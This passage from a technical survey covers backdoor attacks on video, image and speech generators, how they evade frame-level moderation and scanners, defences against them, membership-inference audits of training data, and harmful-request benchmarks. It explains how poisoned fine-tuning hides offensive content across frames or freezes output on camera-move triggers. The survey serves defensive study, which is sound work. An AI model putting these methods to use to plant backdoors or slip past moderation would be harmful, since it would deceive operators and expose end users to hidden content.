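The publisher of a model can plant a backdoor most easily. A contractor who fine-tunes a model for a client has almost as much control, while a data supplier controls only some of the training examples. Truong and colleagues cite poisoned data from open sources and manipulated models on sharing platforms as reasons diffusion models are vulnerable.

Attackers who publish adapters can reach the most people with the least effort. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a popular adapter can gather hundreds of thousands of downloads, and that the main sharing communities generally have no dedicated check for backdoors. The paper's backdoored adapters produced the attacker's chosen image in 99.8% of triggered attempts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, while still doing their advertised job. These results are for image models, not video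 or speech models.

Just training an adapter on poisoned examples worked only about 5% of the time. The trigger phrase contained the name of the object the adapter was meant to draw, and it was hard to train such a small set of weights to produce two very different responses to almost the same words. Lyu and colleagues got around this by changing the training objective. Some clumsy backdoors will therefore fail without any defence, but a competent attacker can avoid the problem.

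### Hiding content in what the prompt leaves open

A ten-word prompt specifies very little of a video, so the generator has to invent the background, the minor objects and how everything changes from start to finish. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BadVideo*, call these details redundant information and hide the attacker's content in them, while the requested scene still appears.

Their attacker is a contractor who controls the fine-tuning. They tested LaVie, a diffusion model with 3 billion parameters, and Open-Sora 1.2, which has 1.1 billion and which they ran with flow-matching sampling. The hidden content took three forms:

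- Spatio-temporal composition splits a message between frames. In the example, half of an offensive word appears early in the clip and the other half later.
- Concept transition turns one background object into another, such as a political billboard that gradually becomes an insult.
- Style transition changes the atmosphere, so that a neutral scene slowly becomes disturbing.

A multimodal language model checked all the frames of each triggered video for the hidden content, and volunteers judged a random sample of 100. The last column gives the Fréchet video distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID, for prompts without the trigger, where lower is better.

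| Model and hidden content | Success, judged by a model | Success, judged by people | Triggered videos that kept the requested content | FVD without trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaVie, clean fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 78.5% | 327 |
| LaVie, composition | 84.3% | 92.3% | 74.2% | 353 |
| LaVie, concept transition | 86.5% | 91.6% | 72.8% | 342 |
| LaVie, style transition | 88.2% | 90.2% | 76.4% | 320 |
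| Open-Sora, clean fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 89.6% | 311 |
| Open-Sora, composition | 80.5% | 79.5% | 72.6% | 355 |
| Open-Sora, concept transition | 81.6% | 83.3% | 71.0% | 358 |
| Open-Sora, style transition | 96.4% | 93.5% | 74.9% | 312 |

The original LaVie, before any fine-tuning, had an FVD of 394. A client who compared a backdoored LaVie with the original would have seen an improvement and probably accepted it. The original Open-Sora scored 342, and two of its backdoored versions scored slightly worse. On triggered prompts, the backdoored models kept the requested content less often, particularly Open-Sora, where the share of videos that kept it fell by 15 to 19 percentage points.

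Checks on single frames did very badly. OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3 Vision caught none of the backdoored videos. GPT-4o caught 12%, or 52% after the researchers told it that harmful content might develop over time. Its detection rate rose from 2% with one frame to 25% with eight and 52% with sixteen. With sixteen frames, each check took 12.6 seconds. The main results do not report false positives for these tests, so even 52% may overstate how well GPT-4o works as a detector. The moderation models failed partly because neither has a category for harm that develops over time, and a scene that slowly turns gloomy would break few services' rules even if it were detected.

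Wang and colleagues also used a multimodal model to check whether the frames contained anything the prompt had not mentioned. Clean videos also contain many things their prompts don't mention, and the model flagged 18% of the backdoored videos and 22% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers put the cost of the attack at $6.33, which covers the computing time for making the 200 poisoned clips but not the fine-tuning. Those clips made up a fifth of the fine-tuning set. A contractor could easily arrange that proportion, but it would be much harder for someone who supplies a few clips to a large dataset.

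### Triggers in camera movements and street scenes

Interactive video generators let a user steer a scene while the model generates it. In *BadAction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in one such generator, Astra, which produces video chunk by chunk and uses flow matching for each chunk. The trigger was a short, fixed sequence of camera movements, after which the picture froze and further commands had no effect.

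The attack froze the video in 91.0% of triggered runs by an automatic measure and 89.6% as judged by ten volunteers. The automatic measure counted a video as frozen only if it changed no more than the stillest of 100 ordinary videos, a reasonably strict test. Triggers in the image alone worked 26% to 69% of the time, and a trigger word alone worked 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the action controls are the most vulnerable input. However, the image and text triggers came from older attacks on image classifiers, so better ones might close the gap.

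They also write that the backdoor preserves the model's ordinary quality, but their own numbers suggest otherwise. Without the trigger, FVD worsened from 345.7 to 759.1. Fine-tuning on only 100 clips may explain some of that change, but a buyer who compared the model with the original would still have had good reason to reject it.

*BadAction* also tests most directly whether image defences work on video. T2IShield looks for unusual cross-attention patterns, and UFID checks whether small changes to an input change the output. Neither examines camera controls. T2IShield caught 50% of the runs with the action trigger, and UFID caught 18%. The paper reports a 5% false positive rate for both, but T2IShield's 98.0% precision implies about one false alarm in 100 clean runs. A looser threshold might therefore have caught more of the triggered runs.

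The same comparison reports that T2IShield caught 86% to 100% of backdoors with image or text triggers. But some of the figures, such as 85.9%, cannot come from a single test on 100 backdoored samples, which is the test the paper describes, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If the result holds, it would mean that an image defence works on video when the trigger is in an input it inspects.

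A backdoor in a driving system's video model can affect what the car does. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked VaViM, a world model that predicts the next few camera frames from the last few. VaViM is autoregressive, not a diffusion model, but a separate module uses flow matching to plan the car's path from VaViM's internal representation of the future.

In this attack, the attacker supplies data and can only add clips to VaViM's fine-tuning set. In the poisoned clips, an oncoming rider with a particular appearance is visible at first but missing from later frames, so the model learns that such riders vanish. With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider disappeared from the predicted frames in 92.5% of triggered tests, and in 86.2% the planner also kept driving. Ordinary image quality improved slightly.

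The same model fine-tuned on clean clips lost the rider in 18.8% of tests, so it was not very reliable even without poisoning. The appendix lists 28 triggered validation clips, but no whole number of clips out of 28 gives 92.5%, so the size of the test is unclear. Shuai and colleagues used recorded footage and did not measure collisions. The poisoning does not depend on the model being autoregressive, so a diffusion world model could plausibly learn the same behaviour, but they did not test one.

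A tester may notice something wrong without finding the exact trigger, because partial matches can also set off the behaviour. A rider in different clothes did so 34% of the time and a bicycle of the same colour 40%, both well above the clean model's rate.

### Speech generators

Backdoor studies of diffusion or flow-matching speech generators are hard to find, although some may exist. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) targets a different kind of system, a classifier that labels the emotion in a recording. The attacker uses a speech generator to make a faint acoustic trigger.

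Speech generators may also be vulnerable to backdoors, even though studies are lacking. They learn from paired examples in the same way, and people share their weights on the same platforms. A tester should vary both the text and the reference recording, and compare a transcript of the whole output with the requested text. This comparison can miss a backdoor that changes only the tone or the speaker's identity. Hybrid systems such as CosyVoice need separate checks for each stage.

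### Checks on the files

Checking provenance is a sensible first step because it takes very little effort. The defender records where each file came from, computes its hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) and compares it with the one the developer published. A mismatch means that the file changed before it reached the defender. The published hash should come from a different channel than the file, since anyone who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash beside it. Specifying the exact version also matters, because a publisher can upload a different file under the same name.

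Checking a file's hash won't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the publisher computed the hash. A malicious publisher's file will match, as will an honest publisher's model trained on poisoned data.

Every component needs this check. HunyuanVideo, for example, uses two text encoders, and a generator may also come with a separate autoencoder, vocoder or prompt rewriter. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) examines how few of an image model's text encoders an attacker has to alter to plant a backdoor. Checking only the large denoising network would miss such an attack.

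Older checkpoints often use Python's pickle format, which can run code on the computer that opens the file. The safetensors format prevents this by storing only numbers and a description of them, but it doesn't stop a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is also stored as numbers. Scripts and extensions that come with a model can still run code, whatever format the weights use.

If a clean copy of the base model exists, the defender can subtract its weights from those of the download:

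$$\Delta W = W_{\text{download}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

A component whose weights are identical to the base model's is as trustworthy as the base. But legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, so defenders can use a difference only to decide where to look. Comparing weights can't reveal a backdoor already in the base, and it is impossible if the developer keeps the base model closed.

### Testing whole clips

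The defender can then generate videos with both the base model and the download, using the same prompts and starting noise, and compare them. Reviewers should watch each clip in full, because the messages that *BadVideo* splits across frames can't be seen in any single frame. If the model accepts camera movements, reference images or recordings, the test has to vary those too.

The main weakness of behavioural tests is that they can easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. A test with 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30,000 clips. The large version of Wan 2.1 takes 31 minutes per clip, as reported earlier, so this test would take more than 15,000 hours on one graphics processor. An attacker can easily choose a trigger rarer than one in 10,000. Behavioural tests are still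 worth running to find carelessly made backdoors and general damage, such as the loss of quality in *BadAction*, but a clean result is only weak evidence that there is no rare trigger.

### Scanning the weights of an adapter

Weight analysis avoids the coverage problem by searching the weights for traces of the trigger without generating anything. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) scans adapters for image models in this way. Adapters are a sensible place to start, since more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were LoRA-based in a June 2026 count by Hugging Face, cited in the paper.

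The method uses the fact that a trigger appears again and again in the poisoned examples. Each appearance nudges the adapter's weights in a similar direction, and the nudges add up to approximately

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta \Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)\, \bar h^{\top}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the part of the trigger's text vector that stays the same across prompts, $\delta_i$ is the training gradient at the layer's output for example $i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by another word's vector gives a small result unless that vector points in a similar direction to $\bar h$. The scanner tests every word in the vocabulary this way. For adapters that change the denoising network, it measures how concentrated the strongest responses are in a few words. For adapters that change the text encoder, it measures how far each word's vector has moved. It then compares the scores with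 those of known harmless adapters.

Liu and Zhang tested a scanner on 840 backdoored and 840 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It flagged 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and 10.95% of the harmless ones. The detection rate ranged from 80% to 100% depending on the attack, and was 100% for the attack by Lyu and colleagues. Detection took a few seconds at most.

If one adapter in 100 has a backdoor, only about 8% of the flagged adapters will actually contain one. The scanner also lists suspicious words, and part of the real trigger was among the top five in 99.4% of cases. A defender can therefore check each flagged adapter with a few test generations instead of discarding them all.

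All of this evidence comes from image models. The scan should suit video adapters that change how the denoising network attends to text, but Liu and Zhang did not test any, and models that process text and video tokens together would need a modified version. In tests on newer image models, the scan's default setting failed for one trigger because the response spread over more than 900 neighbouring words. More importantly, the scan covers only words, so it would miss a trigger in camera movements or in a reference picture.

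Attackers can also define a trigger by its meaning. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made differently worded prompts with the same meaning activate a backdoor, and report a 100% success rate. Liu and Zhang did not run the vocabulary scan against this attack. A second version of their method, which checks each prompt as it arrives, caught all the triggered prompts in their test and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. To check a full model, this version needs a clean base model to compare it with.

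### Catching a trigger while the model runs

A service that has deployed a model can look for signs of a trigger during generation. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Backdoor Sentinel* that an image model's noise estimates normally change smoothly from one step to the next, but jump when a trigger turns the generation towards the attacker's target. Their detector measures the squared difference between neighbouring estimates and raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit learned from 500 clean prompts. An outside auditor can run this check from logs, without seeing the weights.

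The detector by Wang, Gu and colleagues classified 86% of prompts correctly on average on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a range from 74% to 96% over five attacks. The average was 79% on SDXL and 81% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where the researchers tried only two attacks. The Stable Diffusion 3 result is the most relevant to video, because that model uses flow matching and a transformer, as many recent video generators do. The accuracy of a rival detector, NaviT2I, fell to 51% on the same model, so success on an older image model doesn't guarantee success on a newer one. Wang, Gu and colleagues had to replace the noise estimates with differences between successive latents to make their own method work there, and they did not test video.

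The detector can only catch a trigger when someone uses it, so a month without alarms may mean either that the model is clean or that the attacker has not used the trigger yet.

### Retraining or rejecting the model

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data is a poor way to remove a backdoor. In *BadVideo*, the attack's success rate stayed above 80% after up to 100 passes over clean data. The clean set was only a tenth the size of the original fine-tuning set, so more data might have worked better.

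*Backdoor Sentinel* uses a more targeted repair method. It makes 100 variations of one flagged prompt and uses another model to generate pictures of what each prompt should show. It then retrains the suspect model only on the denoising steps where the backdoor acts. Across four attacks on an image model, the average attack success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%, and the repair took about three minutes. Wang, Gu and colleagues report little change in quality on clean prompts.

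This method would be much slower for video. It needs a clean and a backdoored output for each of the 100 prompts, and at 31 minutes a clip, generating them would take over 100 hours before the retraining starts. It also removes only the backdoor that the detector found, and the *BadVideo* tests included a model with three working backdoors.

Rejecting an adapter is usually the better choice, since another one is easy to find or train. A company that has paid a contractor for a fine-tuned model will be more reluctant to reject it. The company can repeat the fine-tuning from a base model it trusts, using clips it has inspected, which discards whatever the contractor put into the weights, including undetected backdoors.

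## Measuring what a generator reveals about its training data

A generator with no backdoor can still reveal the clips and recordings in its training data, including private footage or the voice of someone who never agreed to take part. An audit has to answer three separate questions: whether the model reproduces training content, whether it reproduces training motion, and whether an outsider can tell that the developer trained on a given item. A model that never outputs a recognisable copy of a training clip may still respond to it differently enough from unseen clips for a membership inference test to identify it as training data.

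Copied material in a generated video doesn't have to come from the training data. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) distinguishes between copying from the training set and copying from a reference picture that the user gave to an image-to-video system. If a user animates a still from a film, the film's character will appear in the output even if the developer never trained on the film. Both kinds of copying can lead to a copyright dispute, but only the first reveals anything about the training data. A memorisation test should therefore not give the model the picture whose memorisation is being tested.

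White-box testers can make a similar mistake. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) used CogVideoX-2b, a diffusion model, to fit one clip at a time. As the fitting went on, the outputs moved from the general gist of the clip towards a near-copy. Because the fitting itself supplies the clip, a near-copy made this way is poor evidence that the model memorised the clip during its original training.

### Copied content and copied motion

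For still images, researchers look for copies with a network that turns each picture into a vector. If the vectors of two pictures point in nearly the same direction, one is probably a copy of the other. This method is not enough for video, because a clip can contain one copied frame among many new ones, or copy a movement while everything else looks different. Copied movement matters for privacy because a person's gait can be enough to identify them.

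Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, built a separate measure for each problem. Their content score compares every generated frame $G_i$ with every training frame $T_j$ and keeps the best match:

$$\text{GSSCD} = \max_{i,j}\; \cos\big(\phi(G_i), \phi(T_j)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the copy-detection network. An earlier measure joined each clip's frame vectors end to end and compared the two resulting vectors, so one copied frame could go unnoticed. People labelled 1,000 ModelScope clips as copied or not, and the new score matched their labels with an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.974 for the earlier measure.

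The motion score uses optical flow, in this case the direction in which each pixel moves. $\bar S_{i,j}$ is the average similarity between these directions at step $i$ of the generated clip and step $j$ of the training clip, and the score is the best match over $k$ consecutive steps:

$$\text{OFS-}k = \max_{i,j}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=0}^{k-1} \bar S_{i+n,\,j+n}$$

Any two shots that pan to the left would score highly, even if neither copies the other. The researchers therefore discard steps where all pixels move the same way or hardly move. With $k = 3$, this filter raised the AUC against human labels from 0.758 to 0.974.

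They then tested five diffusion models:

| Model | Training set checked | Clips with copied content | Clips with copied motion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M (video) | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| ModelScope | LAION (images) | 15.4% | Not applicable |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 (video) | 45.0% | 23.8% |

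VideoCrafter2 copied motion almost six times as often as content, so a frame-by-frame check would have missed most of the copying. ModelScope also copied still images from the training data of the image model it was built on. A developer who inspects only the video data can miss this source.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. For the WebVid rows, Chen and colleagues used captions from the 500 most duplicated videos, chosen because duplication is likely to cause copying. RaMViD takes no prompts, so its 45% doesn't depend on such a choice, but it was trained on a small dataset. The motion figures also lack a baseline. One example of copied motion is a waving flag, and flags all wave in much the same way. Running the same comparison against videos outside the training set would show how many matches arise by chance.

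### What later tests found

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models with 1,000 WebVid-10M captions. Four were open diffusion or flow-matching models (VideoCrafter2, CogVideoX-5B, Open-Sora 1.2 and Vchitect-2.0), and three were commercial services (Luma, Pika and Amazon's Nova Reel), whose designs are not all public. The average cosine similarity of generated frames to training frames ranged from 0.217 to 0.252, compared with about 0.7 in a companion benchmark for image models. Potter and colleagues conclude that memorisation in the video models is generally weak.

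The evidence for this conclusion is thin. An average over 1,000 prompts can stay low even if a few outputs are exact copies. The commercial services may never have trained on WebVid-10M, in which case prompting them with its captions can't show what they memorised. The benchmark's two measures also gave opposite results for VideoCrafter2, which was the closest of the seven models to its training data by cosine similarity and the furthest by pixel distance. Its videos sometimes contained watermarks from copyrighted training footage, but a watermark that appears in thousands of clips is easy to learn. The watermark's presence shows which collection the developer used but does not show that the model memorised any particular clip.

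VMDT does not measure motion, and published tests of motion copying on recent models such as Wan or HunyuanVideo are hard to find. This is partly because companies keep their training sets secret, so outsiders cannot search them for copies.

### How VidLeaks audits a video generator

Membership inference avoids this obstacle because the auditor needs only the item in question and access to the model. *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for text-to-video models. The auditor captions a target clip with a public captioning model, gives the caption to the generator several times, and summarises the resulting videos with two scores.

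The keyframe score, sparse reconstruction fidelity (SRF), measures how closely the output resembles the target. It rests on the idea that a model memorises a few distinctive frames of a clip and not the whole. For each of the $N$ generated frames, it takes the $K$ keyframes of the target that are most similar and averages their similarities:

$$\text{SRF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \operatorname{max}^{(j)}_{m}\cos(\tilde f_i, f_m)$$

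Here $\tilde f_i$ is the vector of generated frame $i$, $f_m$ is the vector of keyframe $m$, and $\max^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest value. Suppose one generated frame has similarities of 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.40 and 0.35 to five keyframes, and a frame from another test has 0.70, 0.68, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.60. The averages over all five are almost equal, at 0.654 and 0.652. With $K = 3$, the score averages only the three largest similarities, which gives 0.84 and 0.68, so the first frame's close match to three keyframes stands out.

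The stability score, temporal generative stability (TGS), measures how much the generator's output varies when it receives the same description $Q$ times. For each frame after the opening one, the auditor computes how well it fits the frame before it and the opening frame $\tilde f_0$, and then takes the standard deviation of this value over the $Q$ videos:

$$C_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(\tilde f_i, \tilde f_{i-1}) + \cos(\tilde f_i, \tilde f_0)\big), \qquad \text{TGS} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \operatorname{sd}\big(C_i^{(1)}, \dots, C_i^{(Q)}\big)$$

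Despite its name, the score is lower when the output is more stable, and a low score suggests that the clip was in the training data. If three videos have values of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 at some frame, the standard deviation is about 0.008. Values of 0.85, 0.92 and 0.99 have the same average but a standard deviation of about 0.057.

TGS measures how consistent the scene is, so it doesn't show that a model copies motion. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a score based on optical flow, the AUC fell from 71% to 60% in the hardest setting. TGS also makes the audit slower. It worked much better with five videos per target than with two, and generating five with the large version of Wan 2.1 would take more than two and a half hours at the speed reported earlier.

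The three settings differ in what else the auditor has. In the supervised setting, the auditor has about 500 known training clips and 500 known outside clips, and trains a small classifier on the scores of individual frames. In the reference-based setting, the auditor has only outside clips, such as videos made after the model's release, and measures how far the target deviates from them:

$$A = \frac{S_{\text{SRF}} - \mu_{\text{SRF}}}{\sigma_{\text{SRF}}} - \frac{S_{\text{TGS}} - \mu_{\text{TGS}}}{\sigma_{\text{TGS}}}$$

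Here $S$ is a score of the target, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score across the outside clips. In the query-only setting, the auditor has only the target and adds SRF to 1 − TGS with roughly equal weights.

All three tested models are diffusion models. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, followed by the share of training clips identified at a 1% false positive rate.

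| Setting | AnimateDiff | Mira | InstructVideo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 93.46% / 49.58% | 87.45% / 12.00% | 98.04% / 45.00% |
| Reference-based | 88.68% / 27.73% | 85.34% / 9.00% | 98.17% / 59.26% |
| Query-only | 82.92% / 12.60% | 77.66% / 5.10% | 97.01% / 62.28% |

In the query-only setting, adding TGS to SRF raises the AUC by at most 1.3 percentage points, probably because the two scores differ in scale. In the examples above, SRF differs by 0.16 and TGS by only 0.05, so SRF dominates an equally weighted sum. Dividing by the standard deviations corrects for this, and in the reference-based setting TGS adds 6 points on AnimateDiff.

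### What the VidLeaks results establish

Wang and colleagues chose AnimateDiff, Mira and InstructVideo, which are old by the standards of video generation, because the models' developers documented the training data. A study needs that record to check whether it has correctly identified which videos were used in training. The results show that some video diffusion models may leak whether a video was in their training data, but they don't measure how much Wan, HunyuanVideo or a closed service leaks.

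A more serious problem is that the training clips came from WebVid-10M or, for Mira, from MiraData, while all the outside clips came from a different collection, Panda-70M. A test can therefore succeed by distinguishing the collections, without detecting any memorisation.

The researchers checked for this with a "blind" classifier that uses only the original clips and never queries the generator. It reached an AUC of 68.39% for AnimateDiff, 75.27% for InstructVideo and 82.05% for Mira. On Mira, it outperformed the query-only version of VidLeaks (77.66%), so that VidLeaks result is not evidence of memorisation. The supervised version of VidLeaks beat the blind classifier by only about five points.

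Wang and colleagues reply that differences between collections can't explain everything, because VidLeaks does best on InstructVideo, where the blind classifier is much weaker. This argument is reasonable, and the gap of more than 20 points there is hard to dismiss. But they also call the blind classifier an upper bound on what those differences can explain, which is too strong, because the classifier is one small network and a test that uses the generator may pick up differences the classifier misses. For example, InstructVideo's fine-tuning focused on animals, so it may draw the subjects of its training clips better than the more varied subjects of Panda-70M. That would raise SRF even if the model hadn't memorised any single clip.

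The caption tests on AnimateDiff are also consistent with this explanation. The query-only AUC was 80.67% with the original training captions, 82.92% with captions generated by Gemini Pro and 85.25% with captions generated by Doubao. If the test detected a memorised pairing of clip and caption, the original captions should have worked best. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions bring out more memorised detail. That may be true, but longer descriptions also help a model reproduce a clip it was not trained on.

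A cleaner experiment would randomly hold back some clips from a collection, train a generator on the rest and compare the two groups' scores. If retraining is too expensive, an auditor can run the same test on a second generator that never trained on the suspected clips. If the scores still separate the groups, they reflect something other than membership.

The results at low false positive rates are also imprecise. The supervised tests used only about 100 outside clips per model, so a 1% rate corresponds to a single false alarm. This may explain why the test seems to find more InstructVideo clips when the auditor knows less. The results still show that a test with a high AUC can miss most training clips at a low false positive rate. On AnimateDiff, the AUC was almost 83%, but the test found only one training clip in eight.

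### When most flagged clips are false alarms

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 clips, 1% of which were in the training data. The auditor's test flags 80% of training clips and 5% of the others. Most of the tests above do worse than this hypothetical one. It would flag 80 of the 100 training clips and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 14% of the 575 flagged clips would be training clips.

Even with a stricter threshold, most flagged clips would not be training clips. Using the query-only results at a 1% false positive rate, about 39% of flagged clips would be training clips for InstructVideo and 11% for AnimateDiff. An auditor in the query-only setting also cannot find that threshold, because counting false alarms requires clips known to be outside the training set. Measuring a 1% false positive rate reliably takes hundreds of these clips, although a few are enough for a good ranking.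 In the reference-based setting, three outside clips gave almost the same AUC on AnimateDiff as 300.

The test is more useful to someone with a specific reason to suspect that certain clips were used. If half the clips an auditor checks were in the training data, 94% of those flagged by the illustrative test would be training clips. A filmmaker can also count the flags across 100 clips, expecting about five if the developer used none of them and 80 if it used them all. This comparison assumes that the errors are independent. If the filmmaker's style resembles the training collection, the test may wrongly flag dozens of clips, so the comparison should include clips in a similar style that are known to be outside the training data.

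### Membership tests on speech generators

Research on speech generators is sparse. *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as the first black-box membership test for modern speech generators. It cites one earlier white-box study of diffusion models that included a few early text-only speech systems.

Two tests were run on F5-TTS (flow matching), CosyVoice 2 (hybrid) and XTTS-v2 (autoregressive) after fine-tuning on 3,000 to 5,000 recordings. One checks whether the developer used any recordings of a given speaker, and the other checks whether the developer used a specific recording. In both, the auditor supplies a recording and its transcript and compares the generated speech with the original. Any good voice cloner will imitate the speaker, but a model fine-tuned on that speaker tends to come closer.

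The speaker test worked better than the recording test. On CosyVoice 2, the speaker test had an AUC of 0.980 and found 85% of training speakers at a 1% false positive rate, while the recording test had an AUC of 0.896 and found 28% of training recordings. On F5-TTS, the speaker test was nearly perfect on a set of British dialects, but the recording test had AUCs of 0.800 and 0.844 on the two datasets, the lowest of the three models. Cai and colleagues suggest that F5-TTS retains less about individual recordings because it has no autoregressive stage.

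An experiment on CosyVoice 2 supports this. Fine-tuning only the flow-matching stage left the speaker test nearly perfect, but the AUC of the recording test fell to 0.685. Fine-tuning only the autoregressive stage left the recording test with a higher AUC of 0.818, but the AUC of the speaker test fell to 0.728. In this system, the flow-matching stage seems to hold most of the information about the speaker's identity, while the autoregressive stage seems to hold more of the information about how a sentence was spoken.

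These tests control for differences in the data better than VidLeaks does, because the training and outside recordings come from the same collections. The recording test also still worked at low false positive rates when all the outside recordings came from speakers in the training data. The speaker test's results are less certain because each model was tested on only 50 speakers, including those in the training data. With fewer than 50 speakers outside the training data, a 1% false positive rate can't mean that the test would wrongly flag one person in a hundred.

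These results come from fine-tuning on a small dataset, where a model learns a lot from each recording. They don't show whether an outsider could identify recordings in the much larger dataset that F5-TTS first trained on. They also don't show that a stranger could extract someone's voice from the model, because the auditor has to supply that voice. Published tests of voice extraction from diffusion or flow-matching speech models are hard to find.

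### Reducing the leakage

Removing duplicates from the training data is a sensible first step, because a model sees a duplicated clip more often and has more chances to memorise it. The search for duplicates has to cover individual frames and any image data used to train the base model. Deduplication takes the least work before training, since fixing an existing model means training it again. Chen and colleagues point out that duplicates aren't the only cause of copying, and Wang and colleagues warn that heavy filtering can reduce the variety of the data. Neither study measured how much deduplication helps a video model.

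Another approach adds random changes to prompts or rewords them so that they no longer trigger a memorised item. It comes from image models, where it can lower quality or make the output follow the prompt less closely. It is unlikely to stop membership inference on video. When Wang and colleagues deleted 30% of the words in their captions, the query-only AUC on AnimateDiff fell only from 82.92% to 82.53%. Small random changes to the generator's sampling settings also had little effect on the AUC.

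An operator can also compare each output with the training set and block near-copies. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) describes how researchers use this kind of comparison to confirm copies in image models, searching the training set for similar vectors and accepting only very close matches. If each frame is stored as a vector of 512 two-byte numbers, ten frames from each of ten million clips take up about 100 gigabytes. That is manageable, but larger training sets and motion checks would need far more computation. The check also leaks a little information, because a refusal can reveal that the blocked item was in the training data.

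Chen and colleagues avoid the search by looking for signs of copying during denoising. Classifier-free guidance already estimates the noise with and without the prompt, and an unusually large difference between the estimates suggests that the prompt is steering the model towards a memorised clip. A similar comparison of the changes between frames detects copied motion. After one denoising step, which took 0.7 seconds, the AUC was 0.892 for content and 0.814 for motion, rising to 0.978 and 0.933 after all 50 steps. An operator can stop a suspicious generation early to save computation. Faster models that produce the guided estimate in a single pass don't provide the two estimates this method needs.

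Blocking copies does little against membership inference, which works on outputs that are nowhere near copies. The most direct defence is differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training example on the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. In return, it limits how well any membership test can work:

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

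A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 with $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 10$. In both cases, the AUC of their tests fell to between 0.52 and 0.54, and the tests found fewer than 2% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result, so a stronger attack might do better. At the same false positive rate, the guarantee allows a test to find up to about 55% of members with $\varepsilon = 4$, and it sets no useful limit with $\varepsilon = 10$. If the guarantee applies to single recordings, it protects a speaker who contributed hundreds of them even less.

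The noise tends to make the generated speech worse. Simpler measures protect less. Stopping the fine-tuning early reduced the leakage only somewhat, and adding noise to the auditor's reference recordings or cutting them in half did not stop the tests from working. For video, Wang and colleagues consider differentially private training too computationally demanding at present, and they did not test it. DP-SGD has to cap the gradient of every clip separately, which adds to the already high computing demands of training on clips with more than 100,000 tokens each.

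## Testing how often harmful requests succeed

A generator with clean weights and well-protected training data may still produce a harmful video when someone asks for one. To measure how often this happens, testers send it a set of harmful requests and calculate the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer, because the tests are too different or measure safety poorly.

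### Designing the test

The tester first turns each rule the service has to enforce into a harm category with a written definition. "Violence" alone is too vague, for instance, because a judge has to know whether a boxing match counts. Each category needs enough test requests to estimate its own success rate, since an average across categories can hide one in which almost every request succeeds.

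The test should also cover every combination of inputs the service supports, because a filter that works well on text may never check a recording. A service that accepts text, images, audio and video has 11 combinations of two or more types: six pairs, four sets of three and one set of all four.

Harmless controls are requests that resemble the harmful ones but break no rule, such as a request for a scene from a war documentary. Without them, a service that refuses every request would get a perfect score.

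The tester then has to define success. A harmful request can end in a refusal, a harmless video or a harmful video, and the test should report all three. A video may be harmless because the model steered away from the harm, or only because the model was too weak to generate the scene. In the second case, the apparent safety will disappear when the developer improves the model.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of success, so the tester should also state how many times they tried each request, along with the model version, the date and the route.

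### From text prompts to text with a picture

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind that uses only text prompts. Its 4,400 prompts cover 12 categories, and more than half come from real users. The paper tested two diffusion models, Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora 1.1, and two commercial services, Pika and Gen-2, whose full designs are not public. Averaged over the categories, the share of videos that human volunteers judged unsafe ranged from 41% for Gen-2 to 59% for Pika.

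One category, temporal risk, covers harmful sequences of innocent-looking frames. Volunteers judged 90.6% of Pika's videos in this category unsafe, compared with 3% to 4% for the other three models. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to Pika's ability to generate complex movements and transformations, which the other models mostly lacked. They predict that the risk will grow as models improve.

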